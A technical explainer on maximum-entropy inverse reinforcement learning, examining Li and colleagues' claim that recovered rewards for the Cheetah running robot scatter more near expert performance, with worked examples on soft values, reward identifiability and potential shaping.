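# Why rewards recovered by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning vary more near expert performance

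## How a reward is inferred from expert behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function, the numerical score that its behaviour appears to maximise, from a record of what the agent does. Li, Huang and Su (2024), in *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning*, applied it to a simulated running robot, plotted the recovered rewards against the simulator's, and saw more scatter where the simulator's reward was high. They suggested that this may happen because many reward functions make the expert's behaviour optimal, and the maximum-entropy objective picks the most evenly spread of them. Whether that explanation holds depends on what the objective optimises and how the reward is computed from the trained network.

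### A running robot as a decision process

Reinforcement learning, the forward problem, trains an agent on rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution of starting states, a reward function r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

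The robot is Cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a plane. It belongs to a benchmark that Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) describe in *DeepMind Control Suite*. Eighteen numbers make up its state, and at every time step the controller picks an action of six numbers between −1 and 1. The reward depends on the forward speed v, in metres per second, and on nothing else:

r(v) = max(0, min(v/10, 1))

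The true reward is 0.4 per step for running at 4 m/s, 1 for running at 10 m/s or faster, and 0 for standing still or going backwards. Two very different strides earn the same reward if their speed is the same. The inverse method has no access to the true reward, and researchers use it only afterwards, to check the recovered reward.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step before it: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a Cheetah that runs at 8 m/s forever, receiving a reward of 0.8 per step, has a return of 0.8/(1 − 0.99) = 80. Li and colleagues kept γ between 0.95 and 0.995.

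Expert demonstrations are recorded trajectories of states and actions, without rewards. The expert can be a person or a program. Li and colleagues used TD-MPC2, a reinforcement-learning system they had already trained on the task. For Cheetah, they used 100 trajectories of 500 steps each, or 50,000 state-action pairs.

To compare a learner with an expert one needs to know where each of them spends its time. The occupancy measure supplies this. For every state-action pair it adds up how likely the policy is to be there at each time step, with later visits discounted:

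ρ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) π(a|s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights sum to one. If Cheetah needs 50 steps to get up to speed and γ is 0.99, those steps carry about 40% of the weight and the fast running afterwards carries the other 60%. Averaging the reward under the occupancy measure gives the expected return times 1 − γ, so the return of 80 above becomes 0.8 again.

### From demonstrations to a reward

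In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) define the inverse problem as finding the reward function that best explains a set of demonstrated trajectories, given those trajectories and a Markov decision process without its reward function. They call the observed agent the expert and the agent that infers the reward the learner.

Inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour is an alternative to copying the expert's actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a robot copies, small errors add up and carry it into situations the expert never met, where it has nothing to copy. In the book's example, a robot must drive across a city quickly. Copying teaches it to turn right at a particular intersection, whereas an inferred reward might capture a preference for roads with higher speed limits, which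 still applies on streets the expert never took. However, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so a method needs some rule for choosing among them. Most algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward and adjusting the policy to do well under it.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, puts both steps into a single objective:

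max over r, min over π, of E_expert[r(s,a)] − E_π[r(s,a)] − H(π)

The first term is the average reward under the expert's occupancy measure, in practice the average over the demonstrations. The second is the same average for the learner. H(π) is the learner's discounted entropy, E_π[−log π(a|s)], which measures how random its choices are. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state has zero entropy there, and one that picks between two actions with equal probability has entropy log 2, about 0.69. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls this the causal entropy because at each step it conditions only on what the agent could know by then.

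One can read the objective as a game between two players. The policy player takes the reward as fixed and minimises the objective, which amounts to maximising E_π[r] + H(π). This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a bonus, H(π), for acting randomly. According to Gleave and Toyer, the bonus lets the model treat an expert's suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so the model still assigns some probability to imperfect demonstrations.

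The reward player holds the policy fixed and chooses the reward that maximises the objective. Raising the reward of one state-action pair by one unit changes the objective by ρ_expert(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a), the expert's occupancy of that pair minus the learner's. For example, if the expert's occupancy is 3% and the learner's is 1%, the objective increases by 0.02. The reward player therefore raises the reward of pairs the expert visits more often than the learner and lowers the reward of pairs the expert visits less often. If the objective has no other terms, the incentive to change the reward disappears only when the two occupancy measures are equal for every pair.

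### Soft values, and how to read a reward out of them

Once entropy counts towards the goal, the usual value functions need an extra term. The soft value V(s) is the expected discounted sum of future reward and policy entropy, counted from state s. The soft Q-value Q(s,a) is the corresponding sum when the first action is a. Each determines the other:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = E_π[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)]

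The policy that maximises reward plus entropy picks actions with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a), so an action whose Q-value is one unit higher is about 2.7 times as likely. Taking logarithms shows that Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) is the same for every action in a given state. It equals the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s,a) over all actions, which is V(s). For a robot with continuous controls, the sum becomes an integral. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017), by Haarnoja and colleagues, also includes a temperature β, which sets how much the entropy counts: V(s) = β log ∫ exp(Q(s,a)/β) da. The earlier formulas use β = 1.

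Turning the first of the two equations around gives the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) proved that, for a fixed policy, the inverse soft Bellman step matches Q-functions and reward functions one to one. Written as vectors, r equals Q multiplied by the matrix I − γP, plus a term that depends only on the policy, where P holds the policy's transition probabilities. The matrix I − γP has an inverse whenever γ is below 1. A trained Q-function and its policy determine a complete reward function. The theorem does not establish whether the demonstrations uniquely determine either Q or r.

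A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Let Cheetah have only two actions, push and coast, with γ = 0.99 and β = 1. It is running at 8 m/s in state s and pushes, which takes it to state s′. The trained network gives these values:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Q(s, push) | 50.5 |
| Q(s′, push) | 50.0 |
| Q(s′, coast) | 49.0 |

In s′ the policy pushes with probability 0.73 and coasts with probability 0.27. The soft value of s′ is log(e⁵⁰ + e⁴⁹) = 50.31, which is the sum of an average Q-value of 49.73 and an entropy of 0.58. The recovered reward for the push in s is 50.5 − 0.99 × 50.31 = 0.69, compared with a true reward of 0.8 at that speed. Because the recovered reward is a small difference between two large numbers, it would drop to 0.19 if the network overestimated V(s′) by 1%.

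The formula averages over next states, but Garg and colleagues compute the reward from one observed transition at a time, as Q(s,a) − γV(s′). The two can differ considerably when transitions are random. If Q(s, push) is still 50.5 but one push in ten ends in a stumble, to a state with a soft value of 45, the formula gives a reward of 1.22 for pushing. Single transitions give 0.69 for a clean stride and 5.95 for a stumble, which average to 1.22 over many pushes. This spread appears even though every Q-value is exact. The problem should not arise in Cheetah, because in the benchmark of Tassa and colleagues the next state is a fixed function of the current state and action.

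### Inverse soft-Q learning

Solving the two-player objective directly is slow because each candidate reward requires training a policy to completion and comparing it with the expert before the reward can be updated. Garg and colleagues devised inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn), which avoids this by searching over Q-functions alone.

They began by replacing r in the objective with Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)], which the one-to-one match permits. The unknowns are now Q and π. For any given Q, though, the best policy is already known to be the one proportional to exp Q, so the inner search over policies drops out. The learner's part of the objective shrinks as well. Its reward plus entropy at each step is, on average, V(s) − γV(s′), and when one adds these up along a trajectory with discounting, each term cancels part of the next until only the soft value of the starting state s₀ remains. What is left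 to maximise is

E_expert[φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)])] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

The expression inside φ is the recovered reward at one of the expert's steps. Training raises this reward while keeping the soft value of the starting states low, which prevents the Q-function from assigning high values everywhere.

The function φ appears because the objective of Garg and colleagues has one more term than the maximum-entropy formula above, a regulariser ψ(r) that they subtract to discourage some kinds of reward function. Li and colleagues use the chi-square regulariser, which penalises large squared rewards. The recovered reward therefore depends on the demonstrations, the entropy term and the regulariser, but Li and colleagues mention only the entropy term when they explain the scatter. For finite sets of states and actions, and a suitably curved regulariser, Garg and colleagues proved that the search over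 Q has a single best solution, which also solves the original two-player problem.

When actions are continuous, the method cannot sum exp Q over all of them, so it reintroduces a separate policy network. Training alternates between improving Q for the current policy and moving the policy towards the one proportional to exp Q. The soft value in the read-out then comes from this approximate policy.

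The shortcut works well in practice. Given one demonstration of Half-Cheetah, a similar runner from another benchmark, the learner of Garg and colleagues scored 5,077 against the expert's 5,098. On a grid world small enough for the classical maximum-entropy algorithm, their learner recovered very similar rewards more than three times faster. They note as a limitation that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so the rewards do not transfer directly to a different environment.

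Li and colleagues built this kind of Q-function into IQ-MPC, a controller that plans ahead using a world model (a network that predicts the next state). They recover the reward by the same subtraction, except that the next state is the model's prediction, expressed in a compressed code that the network learns, and the temperature β is 0.0001. With the Q-values from the worked example and this temperature, the policy practically always pushes, the entropy contribution of 0.58 vanishes, V(s′) falls to 50.00 and the recovered reward rises from 0.69 to 1.00. To restore the split of 73% pushing and 27% coasting, the two Q-values would have to differ by only 0.0001.

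## The reported observation and the study cited in its support

The observation that recovered rewards scatter more near expert performance comes from a single plot in an appendix. Li and colleagues drew the plot to show that their controller, IQ-MPC, recovers rewards in addition to imitating behaviour, and they list a positive correlation between recovered and true rewards as one of their three contributions. They remark on the scatter and explain it in two short paragraphs. Both the remark and the explanation appear in the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

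### The controller behind the recovered rewards

IQ-MPC has four parts. An encoder compresses the robot's state into a code, a dynamics network predicts the next code from the current code and action, a group of five value networks estimates Q, and a policy network proposes actions. World models for reinforcement learning usually also have a network that learns to predict the reward, but IQ-MPC doesn't because it never receives a reward to learn from.

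During training, the system draws short stretches of trajectory from two stores, one of the expert's demonstrations and one of its own attempts. It trains the encoder, the dynamics network and the value networks together on two losses. The first is a prediction error, the squared distance between the dynamics network's predicted code for the next state and the code of the actual next state. The second is the inverse soft-Q objective, with its chi-square penalty, which Li and colleagues apply to both the expert's and the learner's steps.

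To choose an action, a planner samples many short sequences of actions, some from a normal distribution and some from the policy network, and runs each through the dynamics network. It scores each sequence by adding the recovered rewards along the way to the soft value of the final state. Then it moves the normal distribution towards the sequences that scored well, repeats the process a few times, and carries out only the first action of the resulting sequence.

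The recovered rewards therefore guide the robot, but it can run well even if the rewards for individual steps are inaccurate. If the networks overestimate both the Q-values and the soft value of one state in the middle of a plan by 0.5, the recovered reward for the step into that state falls by about 0.5, and the reward for the step out of it rises by 0.5. These errors cancel exactly in the plan's discounted total score, but both would appear in a plot of single-step rewards.

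### The test on Cheetah

Li and colleagues took five trajectories from a trained IQ-MPC on the Cheetah running task, computed the recovered rewards with the subtraction described earlier, and plotted them against the simulator's rewards. These trajectories are the learner's own runs, so a point "near the expert" is one where the learner earns about as much as the expert, though its stride may still differ from anything in the demonstrations.

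Li and colleagues do not state whether each point in the plot is a time step or a trajectory. A time step is much more likely, because the formula yields one reward per step. Five trajectories from the same trained controller would give only five points, probably with similar returns, which would not be enough to compare the scatter at low and high rewards. If each trajectory has 500 steps, like the demonstrations, the plot has 2,500 points.

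A trained Cheetah earns little reward only while it is getting up to speed, unless it stumbles later. The points with low true rewards would then come mostly from the first moments of each run, and the points with high true rewards from steady running. These phases differ in more than their reward, and steady running lasts much longer, which affects what a comparison between low and high rewards means. Successive steps of a run also resemble each other, so 2,500 points from five runs contain much less information than 2,500 independent observations would.

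The numerical evidence is a set of Pearson correlations between recovered and true rewards on four tasks. The baseline is an online version of IQ-Learn that has no world model and uses soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm with an entropy bonus. A Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It does not depend on the units or zero point of either quantity, so a recovered reward that was always ten times the true reward would still have a correlation of 1. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in the recovered rewards that a straight line accounts for, and the last two columns show the remaining share.

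| Task | IQ-MPC | IQ-Learn baseline | Variance off the line, IQ-MPC | Variance off the line, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Hop | 0.88 | 0.49 | 23% | 76% |
| Cheetah Run | 0.87 | 0.79 | 24% | 38% |
| Walker Run | 0.91 | 0.65 | 17% | 58% |
| Quadruped Run | 0.93 | 0.88 | 14% | 23% |

The correlations support the claim that IQ-MPC recovers a reward close to the true one, up to scale, and does better than the baseline on all four tasks. The gap is large for Hopper and Walker and much smaller for Cheetah and Quadruped. Each correlation is a single number without error bars, so it is unclear how much it would change with another training run.

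Both methods use the inverse soft-Q objective, but on every task the baseline's recovered rewards vary more around the line relating them to true rewards. The objective alone therefore cannot explain the difference. The world model, the networks or the training settings must affect how closely recovered rewards follow true ones.

A correlation also doesn't show where the scatter is. If true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and recovered rewards equal them on average but scatter with a standard deviation of 0.16 everywhere, the correlation is 0.87, the same as for Cheetah. It is also 0.87 if the standard deviation is zero below a true reward of 0.5 and 0.23 above it. Only the second case has the pattern that Li and colleagues describe, so their evidence for the near-expert spread (more scatter where the true reward is close to the expert's) is how the plot looks.

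### "One possible explanation"

Li and colleagues introduce their account of the spread as "one possible explanation". It runs as follows:

1. Many different reward functions are equivalent, in the sense that they make the same trajectories optimal.
2. From these, the maximum-entropy objective selects "the one with the highest entropy".
3. IQ-MPC trains on this objective, so it learns "a more evenly distributed reward structure for expert demonstrations".
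4. As a consequence, rewards closer to the expert tend to have higher variance.

They add that Freund and colleagues observed the same phenomenon, but they don't derive any of the steps. Their explanation, which might be called the ambiguity-and-entropy explanation, combines a claim about which rewards fit an expert with a claim about how the objective chooses among them. Either claim could be false while the other is true. For example, many rewards could fit even if the objective doesn't pick the most evenly spread one. The entropy in the objective is, after all, the entropy of the policy's actions, whereas step 2 is about the entropy of a reward.

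The move from step 3 to step 4 is hard to follow because "evenly distributed" can mean two things. If the recovered rewards for four steps of an expert demonstration add up to 3.2, sharing the total evenly gives each step 0.8 and a variance of zero. But the rewards could also be evenly spaced, such as 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, which gives a variance of 0.2. Li and colleagues need something like the second meaning, since an even share would make the expert's rewards less variable. However, the phrase "reward structure for expert demonstrations" fits the first meaning at least as well, and they do not explain why entropy would spread the values out.

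Li and colleagues also give no figure for the variance at low and at high true rewards. They could have grouped the steps into bands by true reward and computed the standard deviation of the recovered reward in each band. They show the plot only for Cheetah, although they must have had pairs of recovered and true rewards for Hopper, Walker and Quadruped to compute the correlations. It is therefore unclear whether the spread appears on those tasks. If it appeared on only one of the four, an explanation based on the general properties of the objective would look weak, since the objective is the same on all of them.

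The most direct test would be to change the weight of the entropy term, retrain, and see whether the spread of the recovered rewards changes. Li and colleagues did not run this experiment. They did vary the strength of the chi-square penalty on Humanoid Walk, and found that a weaker penalty can lead to higher Q-values and unstable training. On Hopper Hop, they cut the number of demonstrations from 100 to 50, 10 and 5. The learner still reached expert level with 10 demonstrations, though more slowly, and became unstable with 5. They also added random disturbances to Cheetah and Walker, which lowered performance slightly. In each case they reported the learner's performance or how training behaved, but not the spread of the recovered rewards. Decoding the rewards from the same trained models would have shown whether the spread depends on the penalty, the amount of data or randomness in the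 environment.

### The cited precedent: a graph of successive reward estimates

The study that Li and colleagues cite is by Freund, Sarafian and Kraus (2023), in *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning*. Its method also learns a reward from demonstrations, but defines that reward differently:

r(s,a) = log [p_expert(s,a) / p_π(s,a)]

Here p is a policy's undiscounted occupancy measure. If the expert visits a pair three times as often as the learner, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. The reward is 0 if both visit the pair equally often and negative if the learner visits it more often. An agent that maximises this reward moves its visits towards the expert's.

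To estimate the ratio, Freund and colleagues use normalizing flows, networks that turn a simple probability distribution into a complicated one by reversible steps and can therefore compute the density of any point exactly. One could train one flow on the expert's data and another on the learner's and subtract their logarithms. This works badly, because each flow then has to judge data unlike anything it has seen. Freund and colleagues instead train the two flows together, using a formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

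D(p_π ‖ p_expert) = max over x of E_π[x(s,a)] − log E_expert[exp x(s,a)]

The function x that reaches the maximum is log(p_π/p_expert) plus an arbitrary constant, so −x can serve as the reward. They write x as the difference between the logarithms of the two flows and train both flows on both sets of data. With one expert trajectory per task, their agents averaged 1.01 over five tasks, on a scale where the expert scores 1. Agents that used independently trained flows scored 0.16 at best.

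Freund and colleagues devised the BC graph to show what a reward estimator has learned. BC stands for behavioural cloning, which means copying an expert's actions directly. To make the graph, they first train a cloning agent on the expert's data and record a trajectory every few iterations, which produces a series of agents from poor to good. They then train the reward estimator on one expert trajectory and on these recordings in order, as if the recordings came from a reinforcement-learning agent that was gradually improving. Each update produces a slightly different estimator. The first estimator scores the first trajectory, the second scores the second, and so on, and they plot each score against the trajectory's true reward. Their analysis of the HalfCheetah runner used 375 updates.

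If the graph does not rise, the estimated reward gives an agent trained on it little incentive to improve. But a rising graph does not guarantee success. When Freund and colleagues replaced the flows with an ordinary network, they got a good graph for HalfCheetah, but agents trained on that network's reward scored zero on the task. They chose HalfCheetah for the illustration because cloning loss, true reward and training time mostly change together there, and they describe such graphs as only loosely representative of a real training run.

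For the coupled flows, the graph rises and then drops at the end. According to Freund and colleagues, the drop occurs "precisely beyond expert level", where the cloning agent earns more than the expert by behaving differently. They take the drop as a sign that the estimator has captured the expert's behaviour. This interpretation makes sense for imitation, since a learned reward that favours the expert's behaviour should fall when an agent departs from it, even if the agent runs faster.

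A drop is a change in the level of the estimated reward, and Freund and colleagues do not mention higher variance near the expert, for this graph or elsewhere. A drop can still look like higher variance. Suppose the estimated reward rises smoothly from 70 at a true return of 3,500 to 90 at 4,500 and 100 at the expert's 5,000, then falls to 60 at 5,500, with no scatter around this curve. Estimated rewards range from 70 to 90 for trajectories with true returns between 3,500 and 4,500, and from 60 to 100, a range twice as wide, for those between 4,500 and 5,500. Li and colleagues may have had something like this in mind, but they do not say which part of the study they mean.

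Any scatter in the points of a BC graph would also be difficult to interpret, because every point comes from a different estimator. Two trajectories with the same true reward can get different scores because the estimator changed in between. In an appendix, Freund and colleagues give a better comparison, using one fixed estimator to score all the recorded trajectories. They do this for the first estimator and every 25th one after it. Those plots resemble Li's in that a single reward function scores many runs, although each point is a whole trajectory. Freund and colleagues again draw a conclusion about the level of the scores, which is that the later estimators, unlike the early ones, discourage going beyond the expert.

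Even if the plots did show more scatter near the expert, they would not support the ambiguity-and-entropy explanation. Once the two visit distributions are fixed, the log ratio is unique up to a constant wherever both are above zero, and a constant shifts all steps equally, so there is no large family of equivalent rewards for an entropy term to narrow down. The imitation runs of Freund and colleagues do use soft actor-critic, which rewards random actions, but the BC graph involves only cloned agents and a density estimate, with no reinforcement learning. The same pattern in a setting without maximum entropy would suggest some other cause. The citation can therefore support, at most, the weaker claim that learned rewards sometimes behave unexpectedly around expert level.

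### Three kinds of variance

Part of the difficulty is that "variance" can refer to three different quantities here.

Residual variance is the variance of one recovered reward function across steps or trajectories that have the same true reward. At 8 m/s, Cheetah's true reward is 0.8 whichever foot is on the ground. If a recovered reward function gives 0.6 when the hind foot is down and 1.0 when the front foot is down, and both occur equally often, its residual variance at that speed is 0.04.

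Between-solution variance is the variance at one state and action across different reward functions that explain the expert equally well. For example, three reward functions that differ only by a constant might give a particular step 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so if one of these functions explains the expert, all three do. Their between-solution variance is about 0.027 at every step. But if each function gives the same value to all steps with the same true reward, plotting any one of them against the true reward shows no scatter.

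Sampling variance is the variance of the recovered reward across repeated draws of demonstrations or training seeds (the random numbers that set a network's starting weights and the order of its data). To measure it, one trains several models and decodes the reward of the same step from each. Li and colleagues trained with three seeds per task for their performance results, so they could have decoded the rewards of the five Cheetah trajectories with three models.

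The plot can show only residual variance, because all of its points come from one trained model. Errors from that training run may contribute to the scatter, but one run cannot show how much another would have differed. The ambiguity-and-entropy explanation, however, starts from between-solution variance, which exists because many rewards fit the expert. Selecting one of them removes this variance and does not turn it into scatter among steps. For the explanation to work, the selected reward function must also give different values to steps with the same true reward, and these differences must grow as the true reward approaches the expert's.

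## Theory: which rewards make the same behaviour optimal

The ambiguity-and-entropy explanation correctly assumes that many reward functions make the expert's trajectories optimal, and there are formulas for the complete set of such functions. Some functions in the set give very different values to steps with the same true reward, as the explanation requires. However, the formulas don't link those differences to steps near the expert's level.

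### Ordinary optimality and the feasible set

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. In the simplest version there are finitely many states, the reward R depends only on the state, and the expert always takes the same action in a given state. One can relabel the actions so that the expert's choice is a₁ everywhere. The expert is then optimal exactly when every other action a satisfies, in every state,

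(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, and (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the expert's expected return from each state. The inequality means that the expert's action leads, on average, to next states worth at least as much as those reached by any other action.

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test for any expert because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every policy is optimal when nothing earns any reward. If two reward functions pass, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed picking the reward that best separates the expert's policy from worse ones. The maximum-entropy objective is a later rule for making the same kind of choice.

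Recent theoretical work often keeps all the rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal, which researchers call the feasible set. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) define it as all reward functions, within fixed bounds, under which the expert's expected return equals the best return any policy could achieve. The set is infinite no matter how many demonstrations there are. They also proved that, without further assumptions, no method can estimate it efficiently when the state space is large or continuous, as it is for Cheetah. They instead score each reward function by how far the expert's return falls short of the best possible return under that function, so the zero function still gets a perfect score.

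Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that generates every member of the feasible set when rewards can depend on actions too:

r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − ζ(s,a)

V can be any function of the state, and it equals the expert's expected return under r. The term ζ is zero for actions the expert takes and zero or positive for the others. It measures how much return one loses by taking that action once and then following the expert.

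Suppose the expert always takes the same action in each state. The rewards for those actions can be any numbers, even random ones. They determine V, and a large enough ζ then makes every other action worse. So if there is no limit on the size of rewards, the rewards for an ordinary optimal expert's own steps can vary by any amount.

### Soft optimality leaves one free number per state

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert picks actions with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a), so the action probabilities in a state determine the differences between its Q-values. If the expert pushes 73% of the time and coasts 27% of the time, the Q-value of pushing is higher by about 1. An ordinary optimal expert would always push, which would show only that pushing has the higher Q-value.

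The soft-value equations already contain the answer to how much this helps. At the optimum Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s), and the reward is Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]. Substituting one into the other, and writing ν for the soft value, gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for any function ν of the state, exactly one reward function makes π the optimal soft policy and ν the soft value. If Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s), the sum of exp Q(s,a) over actions is exp ν(s), because the probabilities sum to 1. The soft value is the log of that sum, which is ν(s), and the optimal policy is exp(Q(s,a) − ν(s)) = π(a|s).

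We can see why only ν stays free by counting the unknowns. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The expert's policy supplies k − 1 independent probabilities per state, because the probabilities sum to 1. That leaves n × k − n × (k − 1) = n unknown numbers, which are the values of ν, one for each state.

Cao and colleagues prove the theorem for an ideal case, with finitely many states and actions, a policy that gives every action some probability, and exact knowledge of the policy, the transitions, the discount factor and the temperature. Because the policy is already known exactly, more demonstrations would not remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues attribute the ambiguity to the Q-value, which combines the reward for an action with the value of the states that follow. An expert that pushes hard may get a high reward for pushing, or a low reward now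 and a high one in the next state.

With a temperature β, the first term of the formula becomes β log π(a|s). Li and colleagues set β to 0.0001. For an action that the policy takes 1% of the time, this term is 0.0001 × log 0.01, or about −0.0005, while the true reward lies between 0 and 1. Almost all of the recovered reward is therefore ν(s) − γν(s′) for any action the policy is at all likely to take, and the expert's policy does not determine that part. Fitting the expert would not guarantee the correlation of 0.87 on Cheetah, so some other part of the training, such as the penalty or the networks, must have made ν follow the true reward this closely.

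### Potential shaping and a two-state gait

The free part of the formula has been familiar since Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, how to add hints to a reward without changing which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on that paper with the same title, illustrates the difficulty with a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. Riding one step forward and one step back now earns 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the agent does best by riding back and forth forever. Klassen also quotes a real experiment in which an agent with this kind of bonus rode in circles around its starting point.

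The remedy is to charge for moving back what one pays for moving forward. Give each state a potential Φ(s) and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward of every step from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this addition, called potential shaping, preserves the optimal policies. The reason is that it lowers Q(s,a) by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. The gaps between them also stay the same, and hence so do the probabilities of a soft policy. They proved a converse as well. Any other addition can make a bad policy optimal in some environment, unless one assumes something about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the converse to cases where one has certain kinds of knowledge about the transitions.

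In the formula of Cao and colleagues, replacing ν with ν − Φ adds γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to the reward. All reward functions that explain a soft-optimal expert in a known environment therefore differ only by potential shaping. Under ordinary optimality, they can also differ by the ζ term and by a positive scale factor. Soft optimality rules out rescaling at a fixed temperature, because scaling up the reward makes the expert less random.

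A gait with two states is enough to show how shaping produces scatter. An expert alternates between state A, with its hind foot down, and state B, with its front foot down. The true reward is 1 at each step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The shaping potential is 0 at A and 2 at B.

| Step | True reward | Potential where it starts | Potential where it ends, times 0.9 | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
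| A to B | 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| B to A | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The true return is 10 from either state. The shaped return from A is 2.8 − 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2.8 − …, which is also 10. The shaped return from B is 8, which is lower than the true return by B's potential of 2.

Shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged when the robot can also stall, which keeps it in the same state for a true reward of 0. At B, the shaped reward for stalling is 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, which is higher than the −1 for taking a stride. But the stride leads to A, where the return is 10, so it is worth −1 + 9 = 8 in total, while stalling once and then running on is worth −0.2 + 7.2 = 7. Under the true reward, the stride is worth 10 and stalling first is worth 9. The stride is worth 1 more under both reward functions, and a soft-optimal expert would take it 73% of the time under either.

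In a plot against the true reward, all strides would sit at 1 on the horizontal axis, half of them at 2.8 on the vertical axis and half at −1. The residual variance is 3.61, even though the estimate contains no error and the reward function explains the expert perfectly. This example shows how ambiguity can produce scatter within a single reward function, which the explanation by Li and colleagues leaves out.

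If the reward can also depend on the state a step ends in, it can change in one more way without affecting which behaviour is optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term S′-redistribution for any change that leaves each action's expected reward the same. In the earlier example of a push that sometimes ends in a stumble, the rewards for the two outcomes could change as long as they still averaged 1.22. Cheetah's transitions are not random, so each action has only one outcome and its reward cannot change this way.

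### Where shaping can put the scatter

Whether shaping shows up in a plot depends on what the points are. When one adds up the shaping terms over a run of T steps, with discounting, each potential cancels against the next and only two remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

With γ = 0.99 and 500 steps, the final state's potential has a weight of less than 1% in the discounted return. If all runs start in the same state, the initial potential shifts every return by the same amount. A plot of discounted returns would therefore hide nearly all the scatter that shaping creates in single-step rewards.

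The shaping terms cancel only if the rewards are summed with the discount factor used in the shaping. If the rewards are added without discounting, as in many evaluations, 500 steps of the two-state gait have a true total of 500 and a shaped total of 250 × (2.8 − 1) = 450. A run that spent more time in A, where the potential is zero, would lose less. Undiscounted shaped totals can therefore differ between runs with the same true total, although the effect per step is much smaller than in the plot of single steps.

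A potential can also vary among states the expert does not visit when it runs well. Take two slow states, C and D, in which the robot shuffles along at 2 m/s for a true reward of 0.2. Give D a potential of 2 and all other states a potential of 0. Steps from C to D now earn 2.0 and steps from D to C earn −1.8, while every stride between A and B earns exactly 1. The optimal policy is unchanged, but all the scatter is now at low true rewards. A potential that varies equally at all speeds would scatter the points equally everywhere. Ambiguity can therefore produce more spread near expert performance, less spread there, or equal spread everywhere, so the explanation depends on the rule that selects the potential.

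Ordinary optimality even suggests the opposite pattern. The extra term ζ can differ from zero only at actions the expert never takes, and Poiani and colleagues allow it to be as large as 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. Reward functions that fit the expert can therefore disagree more about these actions than about the expert's own. This is between-solution variance, so it doesn't directly predict the scatter in a plot of one reward function. Actions the expert never takes also aren't always poor, since a different stride can be just as fast. But if ambiguity determined where the scatter is largest, we would expect more scatter away from the expert.

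In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) judge ambiguity in the reward by how the reward will be used. The ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in that use. Potential shaping is therefore harmless when the reward is used to compute an optimal policy. It is also harmless in the IQ-MPC planner. The potential of a plan's final state is left over in the sum of shaped rewards, but shaping lowers the soft value of that state by the same amount, so the scores of all plans from one state shift equally. Shaping does affect a plot of single-step rewards against the true ones, because it moves the points.

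### Restricting the reward to states

The ambiguity shrinks considerably if the reward is known to depend on the state alone. Such a reward doesn't exist for every policy, because in Cao and colleagues' analysis, n states and k actions give n × k equations but only n unknown values of ν. When a solution exists and transitions are deterministic, the expert's policy determines the reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links joins them. For random transitions, the same result holds if each state has enough actions with sufficiently different outcomes.

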